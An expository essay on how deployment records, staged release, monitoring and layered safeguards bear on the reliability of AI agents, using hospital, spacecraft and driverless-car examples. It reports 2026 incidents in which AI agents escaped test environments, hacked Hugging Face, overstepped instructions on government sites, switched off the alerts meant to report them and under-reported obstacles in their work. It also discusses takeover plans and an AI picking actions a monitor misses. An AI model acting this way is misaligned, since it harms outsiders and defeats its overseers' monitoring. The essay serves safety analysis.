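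Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, and they write that critics say the company's own work will destroy the world. Their charge of unfalsifiability is fair to the extent that nobody can observe the final catastrophe in advance and then update their views. But researchers can test parts of the book's argument earlier. For instance, they could use everything they know about one generation of models to predict how the next will misbehave, and count the surprises. Few surprises would support Christiano's optimism about learning, though successful prediction from one weak generation to the next would not settle what happens when a system first becomes able to take over.

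### Which failures are beyond repair

The first full-scale trial of a dangerous technology can go badly wrong and still be followed by others. In 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and killed a disputed number. The failure was terrible, and irreversible for those who died, but the designers were still able to find out what had gone wrong.

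Whether a failure is final depends on what one is trying to preserve. The explosion on Mars Observer ended the mission, but NASA continued. Losing every patient record would be final for one hospital, but other hospitals could learn from it. Anyone who calls a failure final for humanity has to argue that nobody would be left who could correct it.

Repair also depends on equipment that can fail. Engineers could often fix software mistakes on the Viking 1 Mars lander by sending updates from Earth. In November 1982, after the lander had been on Mars for about six years, they sent an update to fix a battery problem, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

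Speed also matters. The French command thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes, which would give France time to move its troops. The Germans moved faster than the French had planned for. One commenter on *Irretrievability* describes all of Yudkowsky's examples as systems that went off course faster than anyone could correct them. By this account, the hospital can make a failure repairable by keeping a backup the agent cannot reach, or by slowing any command that would destroy data.

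For AI takeover, Carlsmith asks when AI systems would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four cases:

| AI systems that could disempower humanity | What it would take | Carlsmith's view of preventing the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | The agent tries | Possible, and worth working towards |
| Several agents working together | They all try, and can coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
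| Several agents acting separately within a short time | Many seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them is not enough |
| Several agents acting separately over a long time | Many seek power before people can correct the situation | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to respond to each one |

If no AI system or group of systems has such an advantage, the hazard rate for takeover is zero, whatever their goals. People could still lose control in other ways or suffer another kind of catastrophe. But in that case, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's claim that a safety mechanism either works completely or fails completely is too simple. For example, an agent might escape from one company's servers, and people might shut it down before a second agent escaped.

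Developers may be able to test whether an AI has the abilities it would need for a takeover. Carlsmith expects many near-term safety cases to rest on claims that a system couldn't do something even if it tried. Deploying the system is then a critical try with respect to that claim. The tests can be wrong if the system hides what it can do, and people may not know when the critical point has arrived. Carlsmith notes that there might instead be a succession of systems, each more likely than the last to succeed at a takeover if it tried, with no definite critical point.

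### When the attacker has to succeed every time

A takeover might need many steps, such as copying the model's weights to another server, obtaining money, and avoiding attention for months. If people detect each step with probability $d$, and one detection is enough to stop the plan, a plan with $k$ steps succeeds with probability

$$(1-d)^k$$

If each step of a 20-step plan has a 10% chance of being detected, the plan has a 12% chance of success, because people need to catch the attacker only once. A commenter on *Irretrievability* asked whether the "curse of oneshotness" would therefore apply to an AI attempting a takeover. Another replied that both sides in a war have only one chance, and one of them can still win. Germany's attack through the Ardennes also had to work the first time.

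The calculation assumes that each step is an independent chance of detection. An AI that knows which actions the monitor misses could choose only those, and then a longer plan would be no easier to catch.

Stopping one plan is also not enough if others will follow. The same commenter doubted that a failed takeover would lead to lasting protection against future ones. If nothing changes after each detection, 20 attempts with a 12% chance each give a 93% chance that at least one succeeds, and the argument from accumulating risk applies again. If people learn enough from each failed attempt to halve the next one's chance of success, the probability that any attempt succeeds never exceeds about 22%, however many there are.

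An accident gives people fewer chances to catch the agent than a deliberate plan does, because an agent that deletes records by mistake doesn't need to prepare, hide or obtain money first. If the deletion takes a single command and the monitor catches one such command in ten, the records are lost nine times out of ten.

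## Continuous testing after release

Once the hospital's agent is in use, staff send it real tickets. These come from the operational profile, so nobody has to guess which requests to include or how often. The record of the agent's behaviour grows with use, the hospital can notice when the mix of tickets changes, and developers can repair a failure and then watch whether the repair holds. But a failure now damages real records instead of simulated ones, so the method depends on someone noticing the damage in time and being able to undo it.

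### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a system that has run for a period $t$ without failure, and asked how likely it is to get through a further period $s$. Suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, and the assessor starts from near ignorance, with every rate equally likely. A system with rate $\lambda$ gets through the first period with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. After a clean period the assessor's probability density for $\lambda$ is therefore $t e^{-\lambda t}$, and the average chance of getting through the next one is

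$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\; t e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

For $s = t$ this is 50%, and for $s = 10t$ it is 1/11, or 9%. If the hospital knows only that the agent has worked for a year without losing the records, it should expect a 50% chance of a second such year and a 9% chance of ten more.

The exact figures depend on what we assume about the failure rate before seeing the record. Treating every rate as equally likely gives a lot of weight to systems that fail very often. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low rates and turns the two answers into their square roots, 71% and 30%. Ten more clean years are still unlikely. Both calculations also assume that no failure was missed. If a reviewer later finds one, the chances under the equal-likelihood assumption are squared, falling to 25% and less than 1%.

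Evidence from before release can improve the prediction much more than waiting can. Suppose a proof or a design review has made the assessor 90% confident that the agent cannot fail in this way. In the worst case, the assessor's remaining 10% probability is on a failure rate low enough that the agent could get through the first period without failing, but high enough that it could fail in the next.

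| Belief before release | Chance of a further clean period of the same length | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Near ignorance | 50% | 9% |
| 90% confident that it cannot fail in this way | at least 97% | at least 92% |

The hospital could defend the second row for its permission check, which is supported by a proof, but would struggle to defend that row for the agent's judgement about which disk to clear.

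### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer lets a small group use the system first and widens access each time a stage goes well. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds security flaws. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, selected security partners and defenders got it first. In a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, the model stayed within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time without its deployment safety prompts, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. Even at the newer model's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 700 breaches, which is a good reason to start with a few users the company knows.

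Staging does not make an unbroken record any more likely. If the first stage lasts $s_1$ and the second $s_2$, the chance of getting through both is

$$\frac{t}{t+s_1}\times\frac{t+s_1}{t+s_1+s_2}=\frac{t}{t+s_1+s_2}$$

which is the same as for one long stage. The benefit is that a failure, if it comes, is more likely to come while few people depend on the system.

Suppose a fault makes the agent delete a hospital's records on one ticket in 100,000, and each hospital sends 500 tickets a day. If 100 hospitals adopt the agent together, they can expect a deletion every two days. If investigators need eight days to trace the first deletion to the agent, about four more hospitals will lose their records in the meantime. If only one hospital uses the agent, the expected number of further deletions in those eight days is 0.04.

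The stage also has to last long enough to reveal the fault. One hospital has only a 14% chance of encountering the fault in a month. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 tickets, which would take 600 days at one hospital or 60 days at ten. A developer who widens access after two weeks without seeing a fault has mostly learned that there are no common faults.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) examined when cautious expansion is justified, with automated vehicles in mind. They found that it can be, but the assessor needs some initial confidence. The assessor can then accept a small risk over a short period and, if that period is free of failures, use the record to support a longer one. If the assessor starts with the 90% confidence in the table, the total risk never exceeds 10%, however long the expansion continues,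 whereas the total risk approaches certainty if the assessor starts in near ignorance.

Early users can also be unrepresentative of later ones. Security professionals phrase requests carefully and notice odd results, so months of use by them without problems are weak evidence of how the system will behave with customers who do neither.

### Watching the system in use

When testers write a ticket for an AI system to handle, they can also write down the correct result. After release, the system receives real tickets for which nobody has done this. Developers therefore use automatic monitors to look for signs of trouble, and people check what the monitors flag.

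OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of evaluations can reveal every behaviour in advance, so testing before release should be combined with continuous testing afterwards. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000. OpenAI then added monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools.

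A monitor that raises no flags may be missing failures. The hospital can check by having people read a random sample of the tickets the monitor did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, missed failures probably affect fewer than one unflagged ticket in 1,000. That rules out a badly broken monitor, but one in 1,000 is a weak limit for a failure that destroys the records.

Monitoring can also detect *drift*, a gradual change in the system's use or performance, but a change in the failure rate takes a long time to show. If the agent's failure rate doubles from one ticket in 4,200, the hospital needs about 50,000 tickets, or 100 days at 500 a day, to have a nearly 90% chance of noticing while keeping the risk of a false alarm below 5%. To detect a doubling from one in a million with the same reliability, it needs 12 million tickets.

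Changes in the inputs are much easier to see. If requests to free up disk space rise from one ticket in 10,000 to one in 100, the hospital receives about five a day instead of one every twenty days. It can then test the agent on those requests, or stop giving them to the agent, before any of them leads to a deletion. The hospital can only notice such a change if someone has thought to count that kind of request.

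When a failure gets past testing, reviewers look for its cause and for what else the same cause could affect. OpenAI built new evaluations from failures it had seen during internal use of a long-running model. Such tests help developers check a repair and notice if the fault returns in a later version. But if developers tune a model until it passes these tests, it may learn to handle only the failures already seen.

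### Why a changed system or a new use weakens the record

Years of operation without a recorded failure don't by themselves show that a system is reliable, though companies sometimes present them that way. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a client who wants to use an existing operating system for a safety function and has logs of about 100 million hours in which that function never failed. This is far more than the standard formula requires, but Ladkin and Littlewood say that plugging in such numbers generally won't work. The client must first show that each run starts afresh, that someone would have detected every failure, and that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones.

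The first condition fails more often than one might expect. The Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up to generate random numbers from the leftover contents, so restarting the machine does not fully restore its starting state. An agent that keeps notes between tickets is much further from meeting the condition.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the word "identical" in the third condition be taken literally. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The supplier's records leave the mode out because it is not part of normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail each time it does, even though every other input matches the old record.

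The $3r/n$ limit still applies when every new input also occurred in the old use, so their demand is stricter than necessary in that case. The limit doesn't help in the maintenance example, because the old record contains no such input.

A condition can also be so constant that nobody lists it as an input. The developer of one moderately critical program assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of earlier operation could not have revealed the dependence, because the signal had always been there. The hospital's agent may depend in the same way on a log server that has never been down.

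Changing the system raises the same difficulty, and AI developers do it often. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna published on 7 October and another update to Luna dated 29 October, 22 days later. If Luna had run for those 22 days without a failure and nothing else were known about it, the chance of it running for another year without one would be about 6%, even if OpenAI had not updated it again.

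A new version usually keeps most of the old one's behaviour, so the old record retains some value. It is hard to say how much, because an update can improve one property and damage another. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the safety findings that OpenAI published with those models on 17 November. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. They were also easier to talk into forbidden answers, and OpenAI adjusted them in response. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, so even the unchanged scores are harder to trust.

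Repairs can have side effects too. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's tentative explanation that the behaviour may stem from training meant to help models resist *prompt injection* (hidden instructions in the material they read). If so, the training introduced a new fault, as some of the corrections in Hatton's figures did.

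Each new version therefore needs *revalidation*: the developer repeats the old tests, adds cases from recent incidents and goes through the release stages again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes evaluations of whether the models obey restrictions and respect warnings, and of how they perform on cases that users had flagged. The hospital could also run the old and new agents on the same 10,000 recent tickets in a simulation and have people read only the cases in which the agents' actions differ. If they differ on 2%, people would have 200 cases to read. This comparison would not reveal mistakes that both agents make.

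### Driverless cars

Road traffic is unusually well suited to gathering evidence after release. Cars drive millions of similar miles, serious crashes are hard to hide, and police and insurers record how often human drivers have them. An operator can limit its cars to certain streets and weather conditions at first and add others later. A fatal crash can't be undone, but investigators can still find its cause, and the operator can then correct its other cars.

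In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

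Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since put far more cars on the road than that imagined fleet. By the end of September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table applies RAND's national rates to that distance.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 127 million miles at that rate | Clean miles needed to show a rate no worse |
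|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 241 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 98 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 1.4 | 275 million |

When around a hundred injuries are expected, a large reduction is easy to detect. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. The researchers work for Waymo, but companies have to report such crashes to the American road-safety regulator, so outsiders can check the counts. Waymo reports a reduction of about 90% in serious-injury crashes over the longer record.

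The same miles provide little evidence about deaths. Average human drivers would have caused one or two deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only put an upper limit on the rate of 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but that is an inference from milder crashes, and the ratio of injuries to deaths may differ between driverless cars and human drivers. Counting deaths also requires a rule for how to treat crashes in which a speeding driver hits a stationary driverless car.

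A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The Austin school district had reported further cases after an earlier fix. Such events barely change a crash rate over 127 million miles. People noticed them because school buses carry cameras and a car that passes a stopped one is clearly breaking a rule.

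For a fault that affects the whole fleet at once, such as a bad update, each update counts as one trial, however many miles the cars drive. If 20 updates have gone out without making the cars more dangerous, and an assessor started by treating every success rate as equally likely, the chance that the next update is also harmless is 21/22, or about 95%. That figure is the same whether the fleet has driven one million miles or a billion. The 127 million miles also span many versions of the software, so they are evidence about how Waymo develops and checks its cars at least as much as about the current version.

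### What AI developers found in 2026

AI agents are a harder case, partly because much of their operation begins before release. During training, evaluation and internal use, they may already have access to real computers, and their errors can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

Internal tests led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, before the public could use it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model was "staying within scope and authorization" and with how it told users about the work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place nearly two months later, though that model did worse than the original GPT-6 Astra in some areas, including how it reported its work.

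Limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed in another OpenAI model, which was trained to work for long periods. In its post of 20 July, OpenAI says that it paused access after seeing new kinds of failure, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited use. Some of the failures were sequences of actions that each looked acceptable alone. A test that judges single actions would have passed them even with the right inputs, so the way tests judged behaviour had to change as well as the inputs.

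A worse attack took place between 11 and 13 July, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations left their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and announced its own involvement on 21 July. The main model involved was a research prototype that the public had never used, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

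The agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed some private data and credentials. OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of the service. Engineers can rebuild servers and replace credentials. But some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, and nobody can guarantee that every copy will be deleted, so the test questions are no longer much use as a secret test.

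OpenAI then found more cases in its own history, and disclosed on 25 September that agents searching American government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, and that in another case they posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. All of it was already public, so the damage was small. Within hours OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, for the second time in three months.

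OpenAI paused training because a model had escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September, based on OpenAI's incident report, and adds that a kill switch failed. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* dates it to 2 September. OpenAI took about five days to pause if the first date is right, and more than three weeks if the second is.

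Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* mentions reports of AI misbehaviour from Anthropic and Google as well. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. A failure rate would also depend on the number of agent runs, since fifty thousand incidents would be one in 20,000 if there were a billion runs and one in 20 if there were a million. The incidents also range from trivial to serious. The review does show that many failures went unrecognised when they happened. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 incidents, most of which had not been public. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety.

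Ladkin and Littlewood's second condition, that someone would have detected every failure, is especially hard to meet when the system can affect its own monitoring. Vedomosti's *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 October that agents working on coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts in the internal system that was supposed to report their misbehaviour. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has closed the gaps. Because a car cannot delete the police report of its crash, a month without reported failures is stronger evidence for a taxi fleet than for an AI agent.

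Outside reviewers can make the record more trustworthy if the agents cannot influence what those reviewers see. In a pilot programme, OpenAI is giving Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material. Apollo's reviewers could therefore find failures but not vouch for the periods they did not see.

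OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Its agents now work in an "offline world" of stored web pages, and Engadget reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluation as well. This protects outsiders from the kind of harm that Hugging Face suffered. It also makes evaluation less like real use, since customers' agents will browse live sites that change and respond. A model might learn to tell stored pages from live ones. The first months of real use after such training therefore need closer monitoring than the clean offline record would suggest.

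OpenAI learned of the July attack eight days late, but the agents did limited damage in that time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and nobody has measured the risk. But if a system could do permanent damage within an hour, monitoring that took a week to detect the damage would only help to explain what had happened.

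## Layered safeguards and shared failures

A monitor can be too slow, a proof can rest on false assumptions about the world, and tests can miss a rare failure. Developers therefore use *layered safeguards*, which are several protections arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Engineers call this approach defence in depth. The online magazine Foom reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety documents that mention it.

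The hospital could give its agent five layers of protection. Training makes the agent less likely to run destructive commands, a second model checks each command before it runs, a permission check blocks some commands outright, a technician approves deletions, and the hospital keeps a copy of the records in another building. If these layers rarely fail together, the hospital may not need any one of them to be very reliable.

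### Five layers and one out-of-date list

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, so the ten together are more likely to fail than the single technique.

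Most real safeguards fall between these extremes. Suppose each of the hospital's five layers fails in 1% of dangerous cases. If the failures are independent, all five layers fail together in one of every $10^{10}$ dangerous cases, a hundred million times less often than one layer alone.

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have the same cause. All five layers rely on one list of servers to know where the backups are, and in 0.1% of dangerous cases the list is out of date. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. The chance that all five fail is now

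$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.009^5 \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. Five layers are then only ten times better than one.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.1000% |

The second layer brings nearly all of the benefit, and a sixth would add almost none. Keeping the list up to date would help the hospital more than adding a sixth layer, because halving the shared failures halves the total risk.

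A cause of failure shared by several safeguards can be easy to overlook. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of alarms, cameras and digital locks that all run on one power supply. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

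### Inputs that are hard for every safeguard

Even if the hospital removes every shared component, so that two of its safeguards have different designers, data and power supplies, they can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This is because some dangerous commands are harder to recognise than others. Almost any safeguard will stop a command that names the backup folder and deletes it. A script that first renames the folder and then clears out "temporary files" might get past most of them.

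In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee put this idea into a formula. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a safeguard fails on input $x$, and suppose two safeguards find the same inputs hard, so that $\theta$ is the same for both. On any one input they fail independently, and both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs in the operational profile gives $E[\theta^2]$. The variance of $\theta$ is by definition $E[\theta^2] - (E[\theta])^2$, so

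$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Someone who knew only the two failure rates would predict the squared mean. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two safeguards fails on half of the hard inputs and on one in 10,000 of the others. Each safeguard's average failure probability is $0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.0001$, or about 0.0051. Squaring this average suggests that both fail with probability 0.000026, or on one input in 38,000. That underestimates the risk because both safeguards tend to fail on the hard inputs. If their failures are independent within each group of inputs, the correct probability is $0.01 \times 0.25 + 0.99 \times 0.00000001$, or about 0.0025, which is one in 400 and nearly 100 times as high.

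When the first safeguard fails, the input has a 98% chance of being one of the hard ones, and the second safeguard fails on half of those. Adding more safeguards of the same kind helps slowly, since each only halves what gets through. Five of them would fail together on one input in 3,200, about 90 million times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Real safeguards need not find the same inputs hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the version of the formula for two different difficulty functions:

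$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_1]\,E[\theta_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

The covariance is positive when the two safeguards tend to fail on the same inputs. It can also be negative. Suppose two kinds of input each make up 1% of the total. The first safeguard fails on half of one kind, the second fails on half of the other, and each fails on one in 10,000 of its other inputs. They then fail together on about one in a million inputs, 26 times less often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller showed that forcing developers to use different methods could in principle produce a negative covariance.

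### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to get very reliable software through N-version programming, which meant having separate teams write the same program and putting the outputs to a vote. Two programs already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs gave different outputs. The approach depended on the versions failing independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption.

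Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program. A version failed a case if it crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from those of the 28th program.

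Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one would be expected, and eight failed together on two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

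The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. The students at the two universities had no contact, yet every common fault found in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both.

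About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that debugging may contribute to this, because compilers and tests could be better at catching one person's slips than misconceptions that many people share. If so, testing improves each version but makes the remaining failures more alike.

The results also matter for the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. Some engineers had proposed running two versions of a program on huge numbers of tests and treating any answer they agreed on as correct. If both versions made the same mistake, they would agree on the wrong answer and nobody would notice the error. The same can happen when one language model checks another.

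Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They also pointed out that N-version programming could still be useful, though less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with a predicted total of about 115. The researchers traced many of these joint failures to parts of the specification that were particularly hard or ambiguous.

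Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure.

That average of 131 combines two very different outcomes. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more often than a typical single program. Voting removed all the failures caused by a given weakness when at most one of the three programs had it, and almost none when two shared it. A developer choosing three programs after only the 200 entry tests could not have told which kind of group they formed.

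### Testing for independence

Safeguards do not always fail independently, and at very low failure rates a developer cannot show that a particular pair does. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), an earlier version of their paper on flight software.

Suppose a system runs three versions of a program once a second and takes a majority vote, and each version has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ per run. The system fails when at least two versions fail. If the versions fail independently, the probability of this is about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ per run, or $10^{-8}$ per hour, which is too low for anyone to confirm by testing the whole system. Without assuming independence, the hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100, so nearly all of the apparent reliability comes from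 that assumption.

To check whether versions fail independently, testers would have to observe how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in $10^5$ hours. Two independent versions would then fail together about once in $10^{10}$ hours, but Butler and Finelli suppose that the true rate is once in $10^7$ hours. After 100 years of testing, there is still about a 92% chance that no joint failure has occurred. The testers might then conclude that the versions are independent and claim a reliability several hundred times better than the real one.

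The experiments on voting programs could detect dependence because the programs failed often enough for joint failures to appear. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute independence for unreliable software but cannot confirm it for extremely reliable software.

The argument applies whenever the claimed rate of joint failures is too low to measure, although AI developers can often run far more tests than aircraft engineers could. Suppose two safeguards each miss one dangerous command in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that both miss the same command only once in 100 million takes 300 million dangerous commands without a joint failure. Testing the pair as a single black box would take the same number, so layering saves no testing. For weaker safeguards that each miss one dangerous command in 100, the same check takes 30,000 commands, which is feasible.

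### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Measured joint failures are scarce for the techniques developers use to make AI systems behave well. Dung and Mai therefore compare the conditions under which each technique might stop working. They chose seven:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
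- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- *Debate* has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split tasks into easier parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.
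- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

The table follows their summary.

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
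| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
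| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses are the expensive ones. Among the rest, Dung and Mai see most promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table under which both clearly fail. They acknowledge that nobody has shown debate working in a highly capable general system.

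Dung and Mai call these judgements tentative, and the judgements are not always consistent. They describe iterated amplification as vulnerable to deception and collusion in their text, but as vulnerable to neither in their summary. Even when two techniques share a failure condition, we can't tell much about how often they fail together until someone estimates how likely that condition is. Most of the seven techniques are also ways of training one model, so they are not successive layers like the hospital's. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently from the seven.

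Their advice on research priorities does follow from the arithmetic. They would often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are largely unrelated to those of the techniques already in use. Suppose an existing safeguard fails in 1% of cases. Adding a second that also fails in 1% of cases, including half of those the first misses, lowers the joint failure rate to 0.5%. Adding one that instead fails in 10% of cases, independently of the first, lowers it to 0.1%.

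### An opponent who looks for the gaps

A reader of Foom's article about the paper objected that correlations between failures do not matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make failures coincide when they normally would not. OscarD similarly argues that an attacker can probe every layer and aim at the weakest part of each, so a single very strong layer may be better than many weak ones. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out a state with access to unknown software flaws.

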